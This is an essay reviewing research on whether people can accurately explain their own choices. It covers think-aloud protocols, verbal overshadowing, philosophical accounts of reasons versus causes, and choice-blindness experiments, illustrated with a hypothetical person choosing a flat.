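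This seems to explain the word-pair study well. The students had attended to "ocean–moon" when they memorized it, but they may not have thought of the ocean when "Tide" came to mind. The shoppers who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings may not have thought about position either.

Ericsson and Simon also point out that in Maier's two-cord experiment, everyone who described solving the problem in more than one step mentioned the hint, while those who said the solution came in a single step did not. On their account, the hint, a swinging cord, led some people to recognize the solution so quickly that they had nothing to report about it. But the explanation could run the other way, since people who noticed the hint had an extra step to describe.

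The two theories are more similar than they appear, because both hold that people infer causes when they have no memory to consult. They disagree mainly about how much people could have reported if asked promptly for their thoughts instead of for causes. In 1980 nobody had properly tested this for the kinds of judgement that Nisbett and Wilson studied.

### Whether talking changes the thinking

A concurrent report is less useful if speaking changes the thinking. Ericsson and Simon predict that saying thoughts aloud won't change their course, though finding words for images may slow people down. Having to explain the thoughts can change their course, because people then have to think of things they would otherwise have ignored.

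In a 1962 study, Gagné and Smith gave people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving disks between pegs, and asked some of them to state a reason for every move. These people found shorter solutions and later did much better on a harder version. In a follow-up study, people who gave their reasons silently did as well as those who spoke, so the benefit apparently came from searching for reasons rather than from talking. Researchers who use the think-aloud method therefore ask people to say what they are thinking without explaining it, and often start with a warm-up task such as multiplication.

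*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked silently, as the theory predicts. All the methods tended to make people slower, though speech itself may account for much of the delay. In an earlier study that Ericsson describes, people spoke in short bursts, and once the researchers subtracted the time spent talking, those who thought aloud were as fast as those who didn't.

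Even if its average effect is zero, thinking aloud could help on some tasks and hurt on others. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) found both in *The validity of verbal protocols*. They gave 24 students four tasks and had each student do each task under a different condition, such as working silently or thinking aloud. The students solved five-letter anagrams, added three three-digit numbers in their heads, completed visual patterns from the Raven's matrices test, and chose the gamble with the higher expected payoff, for example between a 32% chance of $6.90 (worth about $2.21) and a 54% chance of $4.30 (about $2.32). The table compares students who thought aloud with those who worked silently.

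| Task | Expected effect on accuracy | Actual change in accuracy | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams | None | Not significant | +44% |
| Gambles | None | +20 points | +22% |
| Addition | Possible, because of the load on memory | −14 points | +7% (not significant) |
| Raven's matrices | Possible, because of the images | Not significant | +7% (not significant) |

Only about half of the expectations that Russo and colleagues derived from the theory were right. Thinking aloud had no significant effect on accuracy across the four tasks combined, so an average would have hidden both the gain and the loss. However, each comparison involved six students who thought aloud and six who didn't, so a couple of students who were unusually good at multiplication could have noticeably changed the result for the gambles.

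Russo and colleagues think the students' gain on the gambles may have come from doing the multiplication properly instead of taking shortcuts, because they knew their errors would be on tape. If so, the protocols may record quite accurately how the students chose, but the students wouldn't have chosen that way in silence. Similarly, someone who would normally choose a flat by the commute alone might start weighing the rent and the light because an experimenter was listening.

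Age may also matter. Charness reports that thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on Raven's matrices by nearly a standard deviation, enough to move an average person to around the 80th percentile. His laboratory replicated the effect in a second sample, but younger adults didn't show it. So large an improvement suggests that thinking aloud changed the older adults' thoughts.

### Reports given afterwards

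When people report their thoughts only after a task, talking can't change how they do it, though expecting to report may. The bigger problem is what they forget or make up. Russo and colleagues had some students solve problems silently and then say what they had been thinking, with only their answers in front of them. These students made 25% fewer statements about addition than those who thought aloud, and 74% fewer about Raven's matrices. For anagrams, the drop was nearly two-thirds, even though a silent student typically solved one in about 14 seconds, well within the range in which Ericsson expects reports to be fairly complete.

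On the addition and gambling problems, students forgot early steps more than late ones. For addition, mentions of early steps fell by 82% and mentions of late steps by only 30%. If people remember choices the same way, Ines may recall her final comparison of commutes but forget why she dropped flat C.

Other students saw the original problem again while they reported. For addition, they made 13.3 statements per problem, compared with 10.1 for the students who thought aloud. Russo and colleagues suspect that these students reworked parts of the sum and reported steps they hadn't taken the first time. This is plausible, but some of the extra steps may have been real. Adding three columns of three digits takes at least six small sums, and students who were trying to talk while holding the digits in mind may have had no time to mention them all. Without a perfect record of what the students thought,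 nobody can tell how many of the extra steps they took the first time.

### Describing a face

Some memories are hard to put into words, and trying to do so can make people worse at using them. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and had some of them describe the robber. Those who described him were about 25% worse at picking him out of a line-up, an effect the researchers called "verbal overshadowing".

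Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated the experiment in many laboratories with a plan fixed in advance. Participants watched a 44-second video of a robbery, then spent five minutes either describing the robber's face in as much detail as possible or listing countries and their capitals. After working on a crossword for 20 minutes, they tried to find the robber among eight photographs. In 31 laboratories, people who had described him were only 4% less likely to choose him than people who had listed countries and capitals.

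Before all these results were in, one of the laboratories noticed that the plan put the description before the crossword, the reverse of the order in the original study it was meant to copy. When 22 of the laboratories reran the experiment with the crossword first, people who had described the robber were 16% less likely to identify him. The effect therefore seems to be real but smaller than the 1990 estimate, and it depends heavily on how soon people must use the memory after describing it.

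These results don't refute the claim that thinking aloud is harmless, because the participants had to produce a detailed description on request rather than voice their thoughts during a task. Ericsson (2002) draws this contrast between the overshadowing experiments and methods that let people express their thoughts freely. Description also doesn't always harm visual memory. In a study that Ericsson and Simon mention, people who described scenes were much better at recognizing them later. Still, the face experiments are a reason for caution about choices that depend on how something looks. If Ines had to describe the light in each flat just before choosing, she might choose differently.

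### How to tell what someone heeded

The main weakness of the theory is that nobody can directly observe what a person heeds. The theory's defenders can explain a correct report by saying that the person heeded the information, and a wrong one by saying that the person didn't heed it and had to guess. If the person omits something they must have heeded, defenders can say that the person forgot it or just didn't mention it. Without separate evidence of what the person heeded, no report could count against the theory. Smith and Miller's complaint about "content" and "process" applies equally to "heeded". Ericsson and Simon come close to admitting the problem when they say that, for the kinds of judgement in the 1977 review, they "can only speculate" about what people heeded.

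For some tasks, researchers can find out what people attended to without relying on their reports. Anyone who multiplies 36 by 24 in their head by the schoolbook method has to keep 144 in mind while working out 720. If people who used this method often sincerely denied, moments later, that they had thought of 144, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Researchers rarely have anything as definite to check when someone chooses between flats. Ines could have reached her decision in many ways, so we can't work out from the decision which thoughts she must have had. An eye tracker could show that she read the rent, but not that she considered it when she chose.

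People can also be wrong about the effects of things they certainly paid attention to. Most readers of the *Rabbit, Run* scene said the passage about the messy crib had an effect that Nisbett and Wilson couldn't detect. The readers may have remembered the crib and their feelings about it quite accurately. If they were mistaken, it was about how the passage affected them.

Ericsson and Simon can reply that this part of the report was an inference, but then their theory supports only part of an ordinary self-explanation. It gives us reason to believe Ines when she says, "I was thinking about the commute." When she says, "I chose it because of the commute," she also claims that the thought caused her choice, unless "because" introduces her reason and not a cause.

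## The view that a person's reason and the cause of the choice are different things

When Ines says she chose flat A "because of the commute", she may mean what she liked about the flat or what caused her to choose it, and these can differ. Seeing it last might help explain her choice, but she would be unlikely to list that among the flat's good points. Sandis (2015) argues in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* that psychologists often ask people for their reasons and then judge the answers wrong because they leave out causes.

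He starts from agential reasons, the considerations on which people act. By a "consideration" he means a supposed fact about the world, not a state of mind. Ines's reason is that the flat is close to her work. Her belief that it is close is distinct from that reason, even though the short commute couldn't have moved her without that belief.

People can act on a supposed fact that is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She hasn't, but he still acts on her supposed infidelity. Some philosophers would call it only an "apparent reason", because it sounds contradictory to say that his reason was her infidelity and that she was faithful. Sandis counts it as a reason, and his account of the stocking shoppers depends on this.

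Sandis's next premise is that we can always ask why a consideration mattered to the person. The answer might be a mood, an upbringing, a past trauma or a fact about human nature. These are background causes, and he says that agential reasons "nest" within them. For instance, the smell of a bakery may make a passer-by hungry enough to buy a loaf, but the smell isn't the consideration they act on.

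Finally, he holds that a background cause doesn't become one of a person's reasons just because it explains why they had them. If he is right, discovering that cause doesn't refute the person's report of their reason.

Sandis illustrates the difference with Professor Moody, who believes he grades essays purely on merit, though his moods affect the grades. In a bad mood, he finds an essay's reference to the singer Julio Iglesias pedestrian, but in another mood he might have found it imaginative. His mood explains what he believes about the essay, why he treats those beliefs as grounds for a grade, and how heavily he weighs them. But when he says he marked the essay down for a pedestrian reference, he gives his reason correctly. His bad mood is not his "real reason", because he never took it to count for or against the essay.

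Sandis calls Moody self-deceived. If Moody added, "My mood had nothing to do with it," that would be false.

### The stocking shoppers reconsidered

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who praised the knit or weave of the rightmost stockings didn't know why they had chosen them. Sandis thinks these people knew their reasons but were wrong about the stockings' quality. On his reading, they were like Bortolotti's imaginary Sylvia, who chose a pair for a quality she saw in it, perhaps because of its position. Position is rarely, if ever, anyone's reason for choosing stockings, so they were right not to give it as theirs.

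He thinks the researchers confused "the reason for her choice" with "her reason for choosing". Mad cow disease can be the reason for a cow's death, but it can't be the cow's reason for dying. Similarly, the colour of a packet can be the reason for a shopper's choice without being the shopper's reason for choosing it.

Sandis finds the same pattern in a marketing test that the writer Vance Packard described in the 1950s. Women tried three boxes of detergent for a few weeks. Many complained that the detergent in the blue box left clothes looking dirty and that the one in the yellow box was too strong, but they called the third "wonderful". All three boxes contained the same detergent. The women had weeks to form an opinion before anyone asked for it, so the boxes may well have changed how they saw their laundry, and they may then have preferred the third detergent for its supposed results.

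The stocking shoppers had much less time. They presumably thought the pair they picked was the best, since they were asked which was best, but they may not have found it smoother or sheerer before choosing it. Perhaps it struck them as the best, and they looked for a feature to mention when the interviewer asked why.

Sandis's distinction also helps less with the shoppers' denials that position had affected their choice. The shoppers were right if they thought the interviewers were asking whether position was one of their reasons. But if they thought the question was about causes, those influenced by position were wrong, even if they had stated their reasons accurately. Sandis would like to know exactly what the interviewers asked.

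Gascón (2021), in *Why Did You Really Do It?*, draws similar distinctions but is much less trusting of self-explanations. Following the philosopher Maria Alvarez, he distinguishes normative reasons, which make an action right; motivating reasons, which are Sandis's agential reasons; and explanatory reasons, which include background causes. A voter might choose a candidate because she comes from his home town, then defend his vote by saying that she is honest and competent. That is a good normative reason, but it wasn't the voter's motivating reason. In the stocking study, nobody had a normative reason to prefer one pair, because the pairs were identical. Position was only an explanatory reason, because nobody considered it.

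So far Gascón agrees with Sandis. But he also thinks the features the shoppers named can't have played any role in their choices, and he concludes that people shouldn't be confident that they acted for the reasons they give. The study doesn't establish this. The pairs were identical, so no one can have chosen a pair because it really was sheerer, but a shopper could still have chosen one because they mistakenly believed it was.

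Sandis, too, goes beyond the evidence when he says that packaging and position affect choices because they change people's beliefs about the product. The customers in the Japanese cafeteria who favoured the right-hand bin presumably didn't think it held better chopsticks, so position can apparently influence a choice without any such belief.

*Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article in *Philosophy*, defends the shoppers in another way, by accusing researchers of two fallacies about introspection. The fallacy of "equivocal targets" is to expect introspection to reveal the causes of a decision-making process when its proper target is the process itself. A shopper might, for example, be aware of comparing the pairs and settling on one, but not of what made that one look better. The fallacy of "equivocal mechanisms" is to treat reasoning and retrospection as introspection, so that errors in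 them seem to discredit introspection.

Both charges seem fair if the question is whether we can trust introspection. But Nisbett and Wilson's central claim was that people explain their choices by reasoning from everyday theories. Anyone who defends introspection by blaming the shoppers' mistakes on reasoning concedes much of that claim, and the defense gives us no more grounds to believe the shoppers' explanations.

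### Davidson's challenge

The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a problem for anyone who separates reasons from causes altogether. In a 1963 essay, collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he points out that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who hoovers early in the morning may know that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, yet act on only one of these considerations. Since the person believes both, and both favour hoovering early, something else must make one of them the actual reason.

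Davidson answers that the person hoovered *because* of that reason, and he thinks this "because" makes sense only if it is causal. In his view, the cause is a desire, or some other favourable attitude, together with a belief that the action will satisfy it.

Davidson's opponents held that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern. For example, a driver's raised arm makes sense once we learn that he was signalling a turn. Davidson replied that this account assumes what it should explain. A driver approaching a turn could know that he ought to signal, but raise his arm to wave to a friend. He would have a reason to signal, but it wouldn't be why he raised his arm.

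Davidson also thinks that people can be mistaken about why they acted. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive led to the poisoning.

Sandis can accept most of this. He can agree that Moody's belief about the Iglesias reference helped to cause the grade, and still deny that the mood was one of Moody's reasons. But Davidson's challenge limits how far the distinction can defend self-reports. If Moody acted on a consideration, it must have contributed something to the grade. If it contributed nothing, his report that he acted on it is false, even if he believed the reference was pedestrian and this would have justified the grade. Experiments can therefore refute reports of reasons as well as reports of causes.

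A belief and desire can also cause what someone does without being the person's reason for doing it. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) discusses Davidson's later example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally, so he didn't do it for a reason. A reason has to cause the action "in the right way", which is difficult to define. Such cases are unusual, though, so evidence that a consideration made a difference is normally good evidence that the person acted on it.

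### Testing whether a stated reason was idle

A stated reason is idle if it contributed nothing to the choice. Sandis suggests testing this by asking what the person would have done without it. A shopper who cites quality, for instance, gives an idle reason if the packaging would have led her to buy the product whatever she thought of its contents.

Suppose Moody grades the same essay in both moods, with and without the Iglesias reference, and doesn't remember seeing it before. The marks here are invented.

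| Moody's mood | With the reference | Without the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 68 | 65 |
| Bad | 58 | 62 |

When Moody is in a bad mood, the reference lowers the essay's grade by 4 marks, so he is right when he says he marked it down for that. His mood explains why the reference lost marks instead of gaining 3. But the bad mood also takes 3 marks off the version without the reference. Perhaps he found the structure weaker that day, in which case the mood again affected the grade through something he considered. Or perhaps he was just less generous, and part of the grade had a cause but no reason. If he had given the essay 58 in a bad mood with or without the reference, the reference would have made no difference and his explanation would have been false.

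A similar test could work for the stockings. Researchers could tell some shoppers that the four pairs came from the same batch and ask which one they would take. If the rightmost pair's share fell from the original 40% to the 25% expected by chance, the preference probably depended on beliefs about quality. If the share stayed at 40%, those beliefs probably had no effect. If it fell to 31%, they would account for 9 of the 15 extra percentage points, or 60% of the effect. The comparison would be imperfect because choosing a pair to take is a different task from judging which is best.

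Removing one stated reason at a time may not show whether the reasons caused the choice, because another reason may be sufficient on its own. For example, a person might still choose flat A without its garden because of the commute. A better test would remove all the stated reasons together.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt came close to doing this when he asked people about harmless violations of taboos, such as incest. The people he asked offered one reason after another and dropped each when the interviewer showed it was irrelevant, but they rarely changed their minds. Sandis agrees that these reasons played no part in their belief. He says that disgust explains the belief, but that they hold it for no reason at all. He may be wrong about this, since people who lose an argument sometimes suspect, perhaps rightly, that one of their points was sound.

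Other experiments show that arguments can change what people conclude. Gascón cites work by Trouche, Sander and Mercier, who found that people became more likely to solve logical problems when they argued about them or heard arguments. The researchers designed the experiments to rule out that people were just deferring to whoever seemed most confident. These results don't show whether any particular shopper's stated reason affected her choice.

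### Whether the judgement ever took place

The philosopher Peter Carruthers raises a more basic objection. Sandis assumes that the shopper judged her pair to be smoother or sheerer, but she may be wrong that she made that judgement. In *How we know our own minds* (Carruthers, 2009), he argues that people learn about their own attitudes by applying to themselves the ability they use to read other people's minds. Peters explains in a review of Carruthers's book *The Opacity of Mind* that this self-interpretation is fast and unconscious, and that it applies to intentions, judgements and decisions.

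On this view, a shopper might notice that she has picked the rightmost pair of stockings, infer that she must have found it softer, and sincerely report a judgement she never made. She would be wrong about her reason as well as about the softness of the stockings. In the 3:AM Magazine interview *mind reader*, Carruthers cites experiments in which people were as confident and specific in defending choices they hadn't made as in defending their real ones.

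Sandis replies that the people in his examples did make the judgements they report, and that those judgements were false. He also denies that people find their reasons by looking inward. Reasons are considerations about things like flats and stockings, so they aren't in the mind. People know their reasons because it is up to them to weigh the considerations and decide.

This view is convincing while someone is still deciding. If Ines says, "I'll take A, because it's near my work," she is making up her mind, not observing herself. The view is less convincing afterwards. Whether a shopper thought the pair was softer before the interviewer asked is a question about the past, which she can't settle by making up her mind now. The Brains Blog's *Authoring choices and constructing the self* suggests that people who give a made-up reason for a choice may become its authors by doing so. That might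 explain why they stand by the reason, but they can't have chosen for a reason they adopted later.

Sandis accepts that people sometimes invent reasons. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes jumping back before he was conscious of seeing a snake. If someone had asked why, he would have said that he thought he had seen one. Sandis thinks that Gazzaniga probably jumped for no reason, and so wasn't mistaken about his reason. This makes the claim that people are rarely mistaken about their reasons too easy to defend, because whenever a stated reason turns out to have played no part in the action, Sandis can say that the person had no reason, and so wasn't mistaken about it. But someone who says "My reason was X" when they had none has still said something false.

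### Why people leave out what they know

People usually give only part of the explanation for their choices, even when they know more. Davidson imagines a sailor who says he is easing the jib because he thinks it will stop the mainsail from backing. He doesn't need to add that he *wants* to stop it from backing, because anyone can work that out. Someone who says, "I'm hoovering now because I won't have time later," leaves out that the house needs hoovering today. Davidson also observes that what people later call "the reason" was often one of many considerations when they acted.

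The psychologist Denis Hilton explains such omissions by treating explanation as a form of conversation. Speakers normally try to be truthful and relevant, and to say as much as the listener needs but no more. A good explanation therefore concentrates on what the listener doesn't already know.

The explanation a listener needs also depends on the exact question. Sandis criticizes Edward Bernays, an early writer on propaganda, for treating "Why did he buy a car?" as the same question as "Why did he buy a car rather than a piano?" The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that to answer a "rather than" question, we have to identify a difference between the two cases, namely a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of the alternative.

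Suppose flat C, which Ines dropped at once because it had no lift, is next door to flat A. Flat B has a lift but is much further from her work. If a friend asks why she chose A rather than B, "the commute" is a good answer and "the lift" is a bad one, because both flats have lifts. If the friend asks why she chose A rather than C, "the lift" is right and "the commute" is wrong, because the two commutes are the same. Both answers come from the same account of her choice, and each gives the part relevant to the question.

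Lipton's rule still leaves Ines with several possible answers. She chose A over B partly because A had better light and partly because she had seen it last. She has to decide which of these differences, if she knows about them, would be useful to the person asking.

### True answers that mislead

When flat A clearly beat flat B, the light added half a point in A's favour, so Ines would be right to say she chose A partly for the light. But if she mentioned nothing else, her friend would probably assume the light had mattered most, when the commute had counted six times as much.

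Naming the most important factor can still mislead. Suppose B's landlord asks Ines why she chose A instead, and she says it was the commute. He can't move the building, so he concludes that nothing he did could have changed her mind. In the narrow win he would be wrong, because a rent cut worth just over half a point would have changed it. If Ines knew how close the decision was and why he was asking, she misled him by not telling him it was close. If she didn't know, he is no better informed, but she hasn't withheld anything.

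In an example from Sandis, Frank gives a job to Arno instead of Maureen because he believes that Arno types faster. Maureen types at least as fast, and Frank believes otherwise because of an unconscious gender bias. If he tells her only that he wanted the faster typist, she may think she lost the job because of her typing. But Sandis points out that it can also mislead to say that Frank chose Arno because of his bias and not because Arno was the better typist. This is true, but it suggests that Frank wasn't thinking about typing at all. A court would need to know Frank's reason to decide whether he meant to discriminate, and the background cause to decide whether Maureen lost the job because of her sex.

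People can also mislead themselves in this way. A contribution to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) argues that confabulation is dangerous because our explanations are always partly right. If they were completely wrong, we would be more likely to notice that something else was influencing us. "Always" is surely too strong, given Haidt's interviews, but the argument fits Frank. He remembers thinking about typing speed, so he has no obvious reason to look for another explanation.

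## Whether an omitted cause was unknown, left unsaid or replaced by an invention

When Ines explains why she chose flat A, she doesn't mention that she saw it last. She may not know that the order affected her. She may suspect that it did but think it isn't worth saying. Or she may sincerely credit something that played no part, such as the kitchen. These cases can sound much the same to a listener.

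Nisbett and Wilson distinguish several ways of not knowing a cause. People may be unaware of the stimulus, unaware that they responded to it, or aware of both but unaware that one affected the other. Ines knows that she saw A last and that she chose it, so she can only be unaware that the order affected her choice. She may still be right that she chose it for the commute, in which case she has omitted a cause without inventing one.

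The three views of self-explanation lead to different predictions. If people infer causes from everyday theories, they should often miss implausible causes and should be able to explain a choice they never made as easily as a real one. If they report information they paid attention to, helping them recall their thoughts should fill some of the gaps, but not those left by influences they never attended to. If they are stating reasons, they may leave out a cause they know about because they don't think anyone asked for it, and they should mention it when asked directly.

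### Reasons for choosing the wrong face

The best evidence that people invent reasons comes from an experiment that used a card trick. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair they found more attractive. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed the person a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of those six cases, the experimenter had used sleight of hand to swap in the photograph of the other woman.

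People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 cases (13%). Including people who later said they had noticed and picked out a swapped photograph brought the total to no more than 26%. That figure is probably too high, because people who caught one swap were on the lookout for others. People were no better at noticing when the two women looked quite different, but they did better when they had unlimited time to choose. When they missed a swap, they usually went on to explain why they preferred a face they had just rejected.

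Some of these explanations can't have been about the original choice. In *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, the psychologist Nick Chater mentions people who praised a woman's earrings when the woman they had picked wasn't wearing any. Others fitted only the original face, as when someone shown a solemn-looking woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Johansson and colleagues call such reports unquestionably truthful, but the reports show only that the speaker remembered the smile, not that it caused the choice. Many explanations would have suited either woman.

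Raters who didn't know which choices were real scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between real and swapped choices. The explanations were also about equally long. After a swap, people were no more likely to laugh or to be unable to give a reason. They questioned their own motives more often, but only in 5% of cases.

In 2006, Johansson and colleagues looked for subtler differences in a new experiment with 80 people, comparing the wording of 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swapped ones. When the experimenter encouraged people to talk for up to a minute, nouns made up 8.9% of their words about real choices and 7.8% of their words about swapped ones. Positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 explanations. The researchers made nearly 50 comparisons, so we would expect two or three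 significant differences by chance alone.

### Whether people noticed and kept quiet

Moore and Haggard, in *Commentary on 'How Something Can Be Said About Telling More'*, suggest that some participants may have noticed the swap but been unwilling to contradict the experimenter. They also think that when a choice matters so little, it is easier to invent a reason than to accept that something has gone wrong. They say that finding the same effect in moral decisions would be a convincing reply.

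Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, reviews experiments in which people defended political and moral positions they hadn't taken. Vogel also ran an online experiment in which 200 people chose between faces and could press a button to reject a swapped one. Those who didn't know about the swaps missed 58% of them. Those told to look for swaps still missed 24%, and they had no obvious reason to hide the ones they saw.

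More than half of the misses disappeared when people knew what to look for, so many people in the ordinary version of the experiment probably weren't checking, and a few may have noticed the swap but kept quiet. Other evidence suggests that silence is not the main explanation. In an eye-tracking study that Vogel cites, people's pupils reacted differently to swaps they reported, but reacted to unreported swaps almost as they did to ordinary trials. People who missed a swap in the online experiment were also more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected when they saw the same pair again, as if they had come to believe that they preferred it.

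### Split brains and brain scans

Older evidence comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of their brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested one of them, a teenager known as P.S. They briefly showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right. From a set of pictures, he picked a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

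The snow presumably explains why P.S. chose the shovel, but information about the snow couldn't reach the half of his brain that produced the answer. He therefore didn't know the cause, or at least couldn't put it into words, and gave another explanation instead. This is strong evidence that someone can explain an action fluently and sincerely without access to its cause, but much weaker evidence about how the rest of us explain our choices, because surgery had cut the route by which the true answer would normally have reached speech. The case doesn't show how often such information is missing in an intact brain. Researchers have also studied only a few such patients, and severe epilepsy may have changed their brains before the operation.

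Moore and Haggard describe a patient with frontal lobe damage who peeled and ate the examiner's apple. When asked why, he could say little more than that it was there. They regard such cases as exceptions and argue that people generally know what they are doing as they do it. But they concede that people's reasons are easier to revise afterwards, because people work them out much as they work out why a tree fell down.

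Gazzaniga later proposed that the left hemisphere acts as an "interpreter" that constructs stories about a person's behaviour. Vogel looked for signs of this in 57 healthy people, who chose between faces and silently explained their choices while in a brain scanner. They showed more brain activity when they explained a swapped choice without noticing the swap than when they explained a real one. The extra activity was all in the right hemisphere, which counts against a left-hemisphere interpreter. Some of it was in regions also used to think about other people's minds, and some was in frontal regions associated with checking memories and controlling thought. No region was more active when people explained real choices.

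Vogel concludes that people explain both kinds of choice by interpreting themselves much as they interpret others, and that this takes more effort after a swap. That is possible, but the scans can't show where a particular reason came from. Comparing scans reveals only differences in activity, so it can't distinguish remembering a reason from making one up if both engage the same regions about equally. As Vogel acknowledges, the extra activity might also come from a conflict between the face people remembered and the one in front of them. And because participants explained their choices silently, nobody could check what their explanations were.

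### Returning to the moment of choice

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, suspected that when people in these experiments were asked why they had chosen a face, they looked at the photograph in their hand and commented on it without trying to remember anything. The researchers therefore repeated the card trick with 30 people, but after one of each person's three swapped choices, they left the photograph face down and began an interview.

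The interviewer asked the person to go back to the moment of choice, hear the original question again and picture the two faces. The interviewer then asked what the person had looked at first, what happened after that and how they knew they had decided, but never asked "why". After 17 to 45 minutes, the person turned over the photograph. For the other two swapped choices, people looked at the photograph immediately and explained their choice, as in the original experiment.

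| | After guided recall | Without guided recall |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the swap at once | 8 of 25 (32%) | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Noticed at once or identified it later | 20 of 25 (80%) | 16 of 48 (33%) |

(The number of trials varies slightly within the paper.) The improvement is large, even though people had to remember the faces for much longer. It suggests that many people who miss a swap still remember enough to detect it but don't consult that memory. Even after the interview, though, 17 of the 25 didn't object when they turned over the wrong face. Twelve of the 20 detections came later, some after the experimenter had explained the trick.

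The interview may also have raised the detection rate for reasons that have little to do with insight into the decision. People pictured the faces again and again, which is good practice for recognizing them, and Petitmengin and colleagues themselves attribute the higher detection rate to this. The interviewer also knew which photographs were swapped. The researchers could check from the transcripts that the interviewer never described the faces, but not whether the interviewer's manner gave a hint. Half an hour of questions about a single photograph might also make anyone suspicious. A better comparison group would spend just as long picturing the faces without discussing how they had chosen, with an interviewer who didn't know about the swap.

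Petitmengin and colleagues go further and conclude that people's descriptions of how they chose were reliable. This doesn't follow, because people can recognize the wrong face without knowing why they chose the right one. If the agent handed Ines the keys to flat B, she would notice the mistake but might still not know that the viewing order had affected her choice.

The descriptions averaged 2,900 words, about decisions that had taken an average of 2.9 seconds. Some people said that they had zoomed in on a mouth, or laid one face over the other like tracing paper. They may have remembered doing this, or inferred that they must have. The researchers treat the descriptions' consistency as a sign of authenticity, but a well-invented description would also be consistent. They also suggest comparing such descriptions with recordings of eye movements, which would be a better test but could confirm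 only where people looked, not why they chose as they did.

Missing a swap doesn't prove that an explanation was false, either. The few people who missed it even after the interview had all chosen by how the faces made them feel, while most of those who noticed had chosen at least partly by comparing features. Someone who chose a face because it seemed friendly might remember that feeling accurately but remember the face only vaguely.

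### What a swapped choice can show about a real one

Chater argues that if people found their reasons by looking inward, they would respond very differently after a swap. Since they don't, he concludes that people improvise their explanations of real choices too, and that there are no stable beliefs and desires for them to report. Johansson and colleagues mentioned a similar possibility in 2005, writing that on a "radical" reading of their results, confabulation might be the norm and truthful reporting would need to be argued for.

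After a swap, someone who wrongly believes they chose a face has no true reason to give for choosing it. They can comment on the photograph, apply a memory of the other face to this one, or say something vague. After a real choice, they could do any of these things, but they could also remember why they chose the face.

"She has lovely eyes" sounds the same whether it comes from memory or from looking at the photograph, so raters might find no difference between explanations of real and swapped choices whether 90%, half or none of the explanations of real choices came from memory. The similarity is therefore very weak evidence of how often people invent reasons for their real choices. It does show that fluency, detail and confidence are poor evidence that someone is remembering.

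Johansson and colleagues recognize that when a brain-damaged patient like Henry confabulates, others can often check the story against the facts, but nobody knows what a "genuine" report of an ordinary preference should look like. Their method can identify some explanations as definite inventions, but it can't sort explanations of real choices into true and invented ones.

### Telling the cases apart

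Ines's friend can't swap her flat for another without her noticing, but he could try some simpler tests. The table shows the results he might expect if she didn't know that the viewing order mattered, if she knew but didn't say so, or if she invented a story about the kitchen.

| Test | Unknown | Left unsaid | Replaced by an invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the order mattered | She doubts it | She admits it | She denies it and repeats that it was the kitchen |
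| Suggest a plausible decoy | She may accept it | She is less likely to accept it | She may accept it |
| Help her recall the choice before asking why | She recalls the commute but not the effect of the order | She may mention the order | She doesn't recall considering the kitchen |
| Change the reason she gave | She may change her mind | She may change her mind | She sticks with her choice |

The easiest way to find out what someone knows but hasn't said is to ask directly. In the 2005 card trick, asking whether anything had seemed odd would have uncovered only one swap that people hadn't already reported. Further questions, and a chance to sort through the photographs, roughly doubled the total. Silence in answer to a general question is therefore poor evidence of ignorance. But by then people knew about the trick, and some may only have thought in hindsight that they had noticed it. Of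 those who had noticed nothing, 84% were confident that they would spot such a swap. Ines may likewise be guessing if she says that the order probably mattered. If she says that it didn't, she may only mean that it wasn't one of her reasons.

A decoy, such as Maier's twirling weight, helps to measure how much people are guessing. Suppose 100 people saw flat A last, and 40 of them agree that this influenced them. The friend also asks about the time of day, which an earlier comparison has shown to make no difference, and 30 say that it influenced them. Then perhaps only 10 of the 40 knew anything about the effect of the order. The decoy has to be as plausible as the real cause, or people will reject it just because it is implausible. Someone who accepts a decoy may still be right about the commute.

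Ines's friend should ask her to recall the choice before he mentions any possible cause, so that he can find out what she was thinking. If she describes comparing the commutes and never mentions the kitchen, he has some reason to doubt her if she later says that the kitchen decided it, though she may have forgotten it the first time. Recall also can't reveal an influence that she never attended to, and if he keeps pressing for details, she may start to imagine them.

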